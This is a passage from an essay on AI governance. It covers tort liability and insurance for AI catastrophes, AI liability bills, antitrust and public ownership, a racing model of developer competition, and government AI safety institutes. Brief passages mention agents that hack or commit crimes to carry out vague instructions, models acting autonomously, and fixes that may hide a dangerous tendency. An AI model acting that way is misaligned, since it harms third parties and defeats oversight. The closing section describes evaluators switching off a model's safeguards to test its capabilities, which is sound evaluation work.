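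AI companies have also argued that a chatbot is a service, so product law does not apply. *Artificial intelligence on trial*, by Loughran and Jones, describes how a federal court in Florida addressed this argument when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over her son's suicide. The court let her product claim proceed because it arose from alleged faults in the app's design, such as the lack of age verification and of a way to report problems. These alleged faults are in the app around the model, which makes them much easier to criticise than training. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

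Strict liability applies regardless of fault. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger biting off your hand and rubble from someone's dynamite. The owner and the blaster must pay even if they took reasonable precautions, because the law treats keeping a tiger and blasting as abnormally dangerous. Courts have not put AI development in this category.

| Rule | What the claimant must prove | Who bears the loss if the developer was careful |
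|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer skipped a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm | The victim |
| Product liability for design | The design was defective, often by comparison with a practical alternative, and the defect caused the harm | Usually the victim |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity caused the harm | The developer |

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, an assessment of existing American law by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey. They concluded that developers already owe a general duty of reasonable care, even without legislation on AI. A developer that neglects the industry's leading safety practices, such as rigorous red teaming, may greatly increase its potential liability. They were much less sure how courts would treat a developer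 whose model someone else misused, and expected states to differ.

### Weil's plan to charge for catastrophes in advance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks existing law is inadequate for the worst AI risks. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of a longer article, he objects that claimants have to prove negligence and that courts can seldom award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation and are normally reserved for malicious or reckless conduct. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could pay compensation afterwards. The threat of a lawsuit cannot deter anyone from risking human extinction, because no one would be left to sue.

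Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) summarises his three proposed changes. Developers would be strictly liable. They would have to carry liability insurance, with the amount rising with the potentially dangerous capabilities of their models. After smaller accidents that a company can still pay for, courts would award punitive damages to account for risks that nobody can insure.

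Invented numbers can illustrate the case for punitive damages. Suppose a weakness in a model has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, for an expected loss of $10 million. Suppose the same weakness also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a smaller accident that does $10 million of harm. If courts award only compensation, the developer can expect to pay $10,000 for the smaller accident, even though the risk it created has an expected cost to other people of about $10 million.

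Weil would make up the missing $10 million through punitive damages for the smaller accident. Since that accident has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, the punitive award has to be 1,000 times $10 million, or $10 billion.

If a fix costing $4 million would halve both risks, the developer would have no financial reason to pay for it under ordinary compensation, because it would save only $5,000. With the punitive award, the fix would save just over $5 million, so the developer would pay for it even if no official knew it existed.

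This resembles a carbon tax, which charges companies for the harm they do to other people and lets them find the cheapest way to reduce it. According to Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil had worked mainly on climate change law, so the resemblance is probably not a coincidence.

### Why American courts would probably refuse

In the example, the punitive award is 1,000 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court rejected an award 500 times the compensation in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) and one 145 times the compensation in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003). In *State Farm*, it added that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy constitutional due process. At a ratio of nine to one, the developer in the example would pay $90 million in punitive damages, less than 1% of the award under Weil's method. That sum would be enough only if the chance of the catastrophe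 were about 1 in 11 million.

Weil's supporters can make a limited case. In 1993 the Court upheld a $10 million punitive award on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm if it had succeeded. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all the victims of a catastrophe would be outside it. Congress could answer the Court's complaint that defendants had no fair notice of such large penalties by writing Weil's formula into a statute, though the Court might still find the amounts excessive.

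Someone would also have to estimate the probabilities. The award would rise to $100 billion if an expert persuaded the jury that the catastrophe was ten times as likely, and fall to $100 million if another persuaded it that the catastrophe was a hundred times less likely. Serious estimates of the risk from AI differ by more than a factor of 1,000.

Weil himself raises another problem in comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Developers might prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. In one example, a filter that stopped the small accident would save the developer about $10 million in expected payments, even if the risk of catastrophe stayed the same. Preventing the small accident would also remove a warning of the larger danger. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective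 ways of preventing the small accident would also reduce the uninsurable risk.

This condition would spare a developer whose small accident had little to do with any catastrophe. But a court would need to know whether a particular fix had removed a dangerous tendency or merely hidden it. Telling the two apart is one of the hardest problems in alignment research, and the company's own researchers would usually have the best evidence.

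These difficulties led Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung to give tort law a smaller role, mainly as a "gap-filler" until legislators create proper regulation. Ramakrishnan also worked on RAND's assessment, and Anderljung led the 2023 paper on licensing frontier models. Weil (2024) disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers create risks for other people without paying for them.

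Weil is right that a regulator has to know which precautions to demand, while liability leaves the company, which knows the model best, to find them. But to set the punitive damages he proposes, a court would need much the same estimate of danger as a licensing agency. The court would make that estimate after an accident, with more evidence about the model than anyone had at its release, but this would be years later, when the developer might have released several more models.

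### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders. Suppose the developer in the example has assets of $2 billion. A $10 billion award can cost it no more than $2 billion, so its expected cost from the award is $2 million instead of $10 million. The $4 million fix would then save it only about $1 million, so it would not pay for the fix. Liability has less effect on a company the smaller the company is relative to the danger it creates.

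The Future of Life Institute's model state law, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Harm would count as catastrophic if it killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, did more than $1 billion of damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. All developers that contributed to the model would be liable for the full amount, and could then divide it among themselves according to their contributions. A company that published a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by models that others built from it.

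The Institute is among the organisations most worried about losing control of AI, yet its bill would bar developers from defending themselves by showing that a model had acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. The bill's findings trace every catastrophe caused by a model to the people who designed, trained and released it, a claim that critics of the misalignment framing would agree with.

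The bill would also reach parent companies that run a developer's AI work, so a company could not easily protect its assets by putting that work in a subsidiary with little money. But the bill does not require insurance. After a $1 trillion catastrophe, the responsible companies would go bankrupt, and most victims would receive a small fraction of what they were owed.

Compulsory insurance addresses this in advance. If the law made the developer in the example buy $10 billion of cover, an insurer would charge at least $10 million, because it would face a 1-in-1,000 chance of paying out the full sum. The developer would pay for the risk whether or not the accident happened, and however few assets it had. The insurer would have a reason to check the developer's safeguards, because its own money would be at stake.

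### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s, American utilities hesitated to build nuclear power plants because one bad accident could have ruined them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry insurance and limited their liability. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that the limit is the maximum insurance available to the nuclear industry.

Each nuclear plant now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators therefore have a financial interest in how carefully their competitors run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident, they set up an institute that inspects all their plants.

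Price-Anderson has a weakness as a model for AI, because operators owe nothing above its liability limit and so have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond it. Kierans and colleagues point out that limiting liability doesn't limit the harm. Under the same limit, developers would pay 1.6% of the cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

European limits are lower. Under the Paris Convention, an international treaty on nuclear liability, private insurance covers at least €700 million, the country concerned at least another €500 million and a group of countries at least €300 million more, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). These minimums add up to €1.5 billion. The paper also warns that insurers and claimants might disagree about what counts as an "AI incident". People could argue for years about whether a model caused a financial panic, whereas instruments can measure a release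 of radiation.

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) makes the fullest case for copying the nuclear arrangement. Trout wants frontier developers to be strictly liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, so victims would not have to work out which of many companies was responsible. Its liability would be capped, and insurance would be compulsory. He expects insurers to model the risk, monitor developers, advise them on preventing losses and lobby for stricter regulation, since insurers would lose money if rules were too weak.

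Trout also worries about the winner's curse. When several insurers bid to cover a risk that nobody understands, the lowest bid tends to come from the insurer that underestimates the risk most, so the developer pays too little for the danger it creates. American nuclear insurers largely avoid this by insuring plants jointly through a pool.

Weil and Trout disagree mainly about whether to limit developers' liability. Weil's punitive damages are meant to make developers pay for losses too large to insure, and a limit like the one for nuclear power would excuse them from those losses. Trout would accept this in return for a scheme insurers would join. He does not think insurance can replace regulation, so under his plan a regulator would still have to deal with the largest disasters.

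### What insurers will cover at present

In October 2026 nobody would sell a frontier developer close to $10 billion of cover for AI risks. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, so reaching $10 billion would take 200 such policies. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

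Three large insurers (AIG, WR Berkley and Great American) also want state regulators to let them exclude AI from the ordinary liability cover they sell to companies, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusion. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms most American commercial insurers use, published optional clauses that exclude generative AI. These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, while the shortage of large policies affects the companies that build it.

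Insurers mainly fear that many customers will make claims at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not price a fault in a widely used model that caused thousands of claims in the same week. Insurance works when losses happen at different times, as house fires usually do, but businesses that all depend on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could all have losses at once.

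Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks insurers now cover are "silent", meaning the policies neither include nor exclude AI. Hindustan Times cites a second RAND report, from 2026, which predicts disputes over what such policies cover. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step". Marsh has an interest in the matter because it earns its money by finding cover for clients.

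Some newer firms want to insure AI risks. Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Insurers often price AI policies by simulating how likely the system is to make errors, which amounts to an outside audit. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, suggested that insurers could also strengthen the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September. An insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover executives against personal claims if their company's internal controls had reported a safety problem. That would frighten executives, but it might also lead them to keep safety problems out of internal reports.

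The shortage of cover could turn Weil's plan into a ban. If the law required $10 billion of insurance before a company could train a model, and nobody sold it, no company could train one until insurers chose to offer that much. Supporters of a halt might welcome this, but legislators who only wanted safer models would probably do what Congress did for nuclear power and require only as much cover as the market offers. For AI, the market currently offers so little that the premium would hardly affect developers.

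### Laws that expand liability, and laws that limit it

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence from companies, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission abandoned the directive in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, does still help claimants. It treats software as a product and makes producers liable for defects without proof of fault. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt it into national law.

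In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a federal right to sue AI developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of their *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, broken promises about the product, and unreasonably dangerous products. Individuals, alone or in groups, could sue, as could state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general. States could keep stronger laws. Lawsuits filed after the bill's enactment could cover earlier harm.

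According to the bill's text on Congress.wiki, claimants alleging a defective design would still have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is close to an ordinary negligence claim. The bill makes an exception if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) describes a similar exception in a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, under which claimants in such cases would not have to describe a safer alternative.

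Contracts are a further obstacle to holding AI companies liable. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for mistakes made by the provider's AI. The AI LEAD Act would make unreasonable limits of this kind unenforceable.

On 1 October 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which addresses harm done by agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers could face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Operators who knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage would also be liable.

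Six days later, Representative Lori Trahan, a co-author of the FRONTIER Act, released a draft called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This matters because a company whose systems are attacked by someone else's agent usually has no contract with the developer. Trahan's support for both safety frameworks and lawsuits is further evidence against the crowding-out claim.

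Hawley told a Senate hearing that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity, and he objected to companies that describe their products as out of control without accepting responsibility for the harm. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him complaining of "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". He shares the critics' suspicion of the misalignment framing, and that suspicion led him to propose a stricter law. The companies' warnings made liability more attractive, at least for him.

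Other politicians have tried to protect developers. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed immunity for developers of products used by licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers published a model card (a description of the model and its limits) and key design specifications, according to PYMNTS. In March 2026 the White House went further and asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers when other people use their models unlawfully, according to Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026).

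Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that by October the administration had changed its emphasis and embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland expects conflicts over who pays. The two positions are compatible if developers are held responsible for what their models do unprompted and criminals for misuse. Many cases will be hard to classify, such as when a user gives an agent a vague instruction and the agent commits a crime to carry it out.

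State lawmakers have tried both to expand and to limit liability for harm caused by AI. Since January 2026, a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers of large models compensate bystanders whenever the model's behaviour would have counted as negligence or deliberate wrongdoing by a human. Claimants would not have had to explain what went wrong in training. A 2025 California bill would have given developers a defence in injury lawsuits if a state-approved private body had certified their models.

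Most state proposals in 2026 concerned present harms. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (2026) lists bills on sexual deepfakes, AI companions, privacy and healthcare. These bills progressed during the debate about rogue agents, but their backers may have paid little attention to it.

Congress had enacted none of the federal bills by early December. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Democrats, who won both chambers in November, may try to clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm.

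### Company practice as the standard of care

Liability constrains AI companies from outside, but judges and insurers need some idea of what a careful developer does, and they will often get it from the developers. In a negligence case, a lawyer can point to what other companies do. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all test for some danger before release, a competitor that does not will have trouble arguing that it was careful. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, therefore already have some legal force. RAND's assessment similarly suggests that people who want safer AI should develop new safety procedures and publicise them, partly because courts may come to expect them.

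An in-house technical fix can thus become something like a legal duty for the rest of the industry. Even a safety framework that carries no penalty may help a claimant years later, if the company departed from it without good reason. But this also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks and to avoid being the first to adopt an expensive safeguard that courts might then always expect of them.

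Insurers are likely to have a similar effect. An insurer with no record of past AI disasters has to base its premiums on tests and safeguards, most of which the leading developers designed. A company can therefore lower its premium more by matching its competitors' practices than by using a method the insurer does not understand.

Following common practice doesn't always protect a defendant, however. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver and its owner lost in court, even though few tugs carried one. Learned Hand, again the judge, compared the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo and found that the whole trade had been too slow to adopt it. A claimant could make the same argument against every frontier developer at once, but would need an expert witness who could identify a cheap precaution that all of them had skipped. Many of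 the people with enough knowledge to testify are employed by the companies or have inside access only under confidentiality agreements.

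## Competition law and public ownership

Licences, compute caps and lawsuits would restrict the companies that build frontier models but leave them under the same owners. Many critics of the misalignment framing think ownership is the problem. They want governments to use competition law (antitrust law, in the United States) against the largest technology companies, and to fund publicly owned computing power and models.

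In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects to a "misplaced focus" on whether a single AI system is good or bad. It would rather ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, which it links to Microsoft's monopoly, is good for society. On this view, alignment research could succeed completely without reducing the main harm, because a model that does exactly what its owner intends gives the owner more power.

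### Who owns frontier AI

AI Now counts Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as the six main AI companies. Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are also the three largest cloud providers, which rent out the computers in their data centres. They received a little over 60% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, according to industry estimates.

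In January 2025 staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, published a study of the three partnerships, worth over $20 billion. The cloud companies had varying rights of consultation, control and exclusivity over the developers, according to *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025). Tech Monitor also lists concerns that the cloud companies might restrict other developers' access to computing power and engineers, that their partners might find it hard to switch providers, and that the cloud companies could learn a partner's technical secrets while building competing models.

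The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) states on its cover that the staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, dissented from part of the report.

The financial ties have grown since. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI at roughly 27% and reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Amazon also sells its own models, so it now profits when a competitor does well. In 2024, OpenAI's antitrust counsel told regulators that AI was "a highly competitive marketplace" with falling prices. She may have been right about prices, because a few companies can compete hard for customers even if they depend on the same suppliers.

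### Blocking deals and splitting companies

Competition authorities can block a merger that would substantially reduce competition. AI partnerships often fall outside this power because nobody buys a whole company. In 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection. That April the head of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority warned of an "interconnected web" of such deals, according to Bloomberg's *Big Tech’s Call for Light Touch on AI Falls Flat With Enforcers* (2024). Her agency then examined Microsoft's arrangements with OpenAI and Inflection, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. It blocked none of them and decided that British merger law applied only to the Inflection deal.

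Structural separation prohibits a company from running certain businesses together. In 1906 Congress barred American railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railway that also mined coal could overcharge other mines or delay their shipments. A similar rule for AI would make Google, Microsoft and Amazon choose between renting computers to AI developers and selling models that compete with those developers' models.

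A milder remedy is interoperability, which requires a company's products to work with its competitors' so that customers can leave. American judges have preferred such remedies to breakups. In September 2026 a federal judge declined to make Google sell its advertising exchange, although she had found that Google held illegal monopolies. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that she instead ordered Google to work with an open industry standard and let publishers export their data, under six years of monitoring. The judge in the Google search case had also relied on rules of conduct. If judges won't split a company that has lost a monopoly case, they are unlikely to split cloud companies from AI developers without a new statute.

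None of these measures would have made GPT-4o less flattering or kept OpenAI's models out of Hugging Face. Separation might increase the pressure to release models early, because a developer without a rich parent company needs revenue sooner.

### Public computing and public ownership

AI Now also wants governments to invest in public goods, so that technology doesn't depend on large private companies. Some have begun to. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in 2025, has about 5,400 advanced Nvidia chips, a small fraction of the number leading developers use to train a frontier model. The American government has been piloting a national research resource since 2024, although much of its equipment and computing credit comes from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft.

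Public computing would only partly help alignment researchers outside companies, because the developers would still control the weights of frontier models. A public body could train its own model, as Swiss universities did in 2025 with Apertus, which is fully open to inspection but far from the frontier.

The case for public ownership can start from misalignment. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, O'Reilly (2023) compares corporations to misaligned machines told to increase profits. Executives nominally control them, but stock options reward the executives for increasing profits too. He concludes that AI will inherit its owners' objectives unless corporate objectives change, though he proposes only registration, disclosure and audits. A government that accepted his diagnosis could go further and take over a developer, which would remove shareholder pressure.

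Public ownership would not remove every pressure to take risks. In 1986 NASA, a public agency, launched the space shuttle Challenger despite engineers' warnings, partly to keep to its schedule. A state-owned developer racing Chinese developers could behave the same way, and it would still need researchers who could align its models.

### What safety organisations ask for

Competition and ownership are marginal in the main proposals of four safety organisations:

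| Organisation | Proposal | Main demands | On competition or ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) | Audits, limits on compute, national agencies, liability, protection against leaks, research funding, standards for AI-made content | No recommendation |
| MIRI | Draft treaty (2025) | A ban on large training runs, inspection of chips, limits on research | No change of ownership; companies keep their existing models |
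| ControlAI | Its main campaign | An international ban on superintelligence | Not part of the demand |
| Center for AI Safety's political arm | SB 1047, which it co-sponsored (2024) | Safety duties for the largest developers | Planning for a public computing cluster, CalCompute |

CalCompute is the clearest exception, but it may not have been the organisation's idea, since a state senator wrote the bill. Companies also leave out competition law and public ownership. According to Mowshowitz, the five legislative principles Amodei published in November cover risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and pacing.

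Four organisations are a small sample, and each has published much more than these proposals. FLI offered up to $4 million in 2024 for projects on preventing AI from concentrating power. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Claire Dennis and Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, proposed that member states jointly support a single institution, the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. So safety advocates do sometimes propose public ownership, but as a way to have fewer developers, whereas AI Now wants to break up big companies to spread power more widely.

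### Fewer developers or more

The argument for having few developers has a mathematical version. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses how careful to be, from s = 0 (no precautions) to s = 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe win as with its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

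In the simplest version nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own. Cutting care slightly raises a team's chance of winning at a rate of 1/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth e × s. The cost is a greater risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The two balance when e × s/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(n × e), up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

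| Teams | Complete enemies (e = 1) | Half as hostile (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

In the model, disaster becomes more likely with more teams or more enmity between them, and two bitter enemies are about as dangerous as four or five milder ones. The model leaves out regulators, lawsuits and everything the winner does afterwards. The last omission matters most to AI Now, which would count a safe victory by one company as a political disaster. AI Now also warns that banks, hospitals and schools that rely on the same cloud provider could all fail at once.

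The present market may have the disadvantages of both concentration and competition. Karpf describes a handful of unencumbered companies in an outright race for customers and investors, and calls this a recipe for the worst outcomes. With so few competitors already, making them less hostile to each other might do more for safety than reducing their number. An agreement to slow down would be the obvious way to do that, but competition law is an obstacle to one.

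### Why an agreed slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Judges examine most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They usually treat some kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, which means they condemn them without considering the companies' justifications.

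Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applied this law to a scheme in which all developers pause when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Companies that each decide alone to pause break no law, because they have made no agreement. A contract to pause together looks like a limit on output, and a judge might well condemn it *per se*. If every company instead signed separately with the same independent auditor, the companies would have a somewhat better case for being judged under the rule of reason. A pause required by statute would be legal.

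A sincere concern for safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe work. As *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recounts, the Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the policy of the antitrust laws. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output in the end and are lawful. Judges have not yet ruled on such an agreement between AI developers.

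On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google on behalf of other paying customers. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down alone but object to "collective restraint". Their evidence includes the other executives' public support for Amodei and the July letter from employees. This evidence seems thin, since people can praise a proposal without agreeing to carry it out.

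Even a weak suit can deter companies, because winning plaintiffs receive three times their losses. Suppose 50 million people pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes the service worth 10% less. Their losses would be $1.2 billion a year, and if the companies lost the suit, they would owe $3.6 billion for each year.

A European case shows why enforcers distrust technical cooperation. Carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhausts agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them around $1 billion, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. AI companies that wrote a common safety standard could likewise treat it as a maximum.

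### The request for a waiver

Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". AI companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and needed no waiver.

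Enforcers from both parties were sceptical of an exemption. Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking regulation and an exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, said existing law was enough. Jonathan Kanter, Biden's antitrust chief at the Justice Department, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. The department was considering new guidance, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A 2014 policy statement already reassures companies that share technical information about cyberattacks, but it doesn't cover agreements on release dates or the pace of development.

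Felstead surveys several possible changes. A 1993 law requires courts to judge research joint ventures under the rule of reason and lets the ventures limit any damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could add an exception for pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would exempt exchanges of information or assistance meant to reduce risks from frontier models. Enforcers could also replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. New guidelines would be quicker than legislation, but they would not stop customers from suing.

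*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Smaller companies have reason to agree, because the largest developers could use safety talks to decide when everyone releases new models. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by a few companies "behind an antitrust waiver".

### Whether misalignment displaced antitrust

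The critics are right that safety organisations seldom put competition or ownership first. This is evidence for the crowding-out claim only if talk of misalignment reduced support for these remedies, and the history of enforcement suggests that it didn't. The FTC opened its study of AI partnerships in January 2024, after a year of prominent news coverage of extinction warnings. The government won its monopoly cases against Google in 2024 and 2025. The judges who then rejected its requests for breakups were ruling on search engines and advertising.

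The misalignment framing could more plausibly steer remedies through funding. Some of the hundreds of millions of dollars that charities spend on AI safety each year could have paid for antitrust lawyers and economists. But nobody has shown that donors would have spent it that way, and those who give to prevent extinction might otherwise have funded work on pandemics.

The request for a waiver fits the critics' suspicions better. A company that fears misalignment asked for relief from an external constraint so that developers could manage the danger among themselves. Yet the request made competition law more prominent, and by November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was asking lawyers, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether safety cooperation needed special protection. The conflict with competition law also arises only when companies arrange slowdowns privately. MIRI and PauseAI want governments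 to impose the halt, and companies that stop because the law requires it need no exemption.

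## Government AI safety institutes

Licensing agencies, and courts hearing cases about a model's design, need people who can test frontier models and don't work for the companies that build them. Several governments have set up institutes to employ such people. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who created the first institute, said "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework" in an interview quoted in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

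Sunak launched Britain's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when he hosted a summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same week. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan.

Governments have renamed their AI safety institutes as politics changed. In February 2025 Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The European Commission's AI Office, which opened in 2024, differs from these institutes because it enforces a law.

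### What each body can do

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Test models and advise the government | Test models for national security risks and help industry develop standards | Enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
| Funding | £66 million a year | About $10 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
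| How it gets a model | The company agrees | The company agrees | The company must give access if the office demands it |
| What it can do about a dangerous model | Tell the developer, warn ministers, publish | Tell the developer and other agencies | Require changes, or have the model restricted or withdrawn |

The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, which makes it one of the larger employers in the field. The British government gives it priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of computing power. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the institute's American counterpart at about an eighth of the British one, which is small for a country where most frontier developers are based.

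The American centre still has considerable access to companies' models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and specialists from other agencies can take part. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024, but the centre had since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Because no statute backs these agreements, they can change whenever the government or the company wants.

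### One test, from the model's arrival to publication

OpenAI voluntarily gave the British institute a version of GPT-6.2 Astra to test before it began selling the model in November 2026. It had also given the institute a version of the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards against hacking switched off. Testers do this to learn what a model is capable of, which is hard to measure when the model refuses to help.

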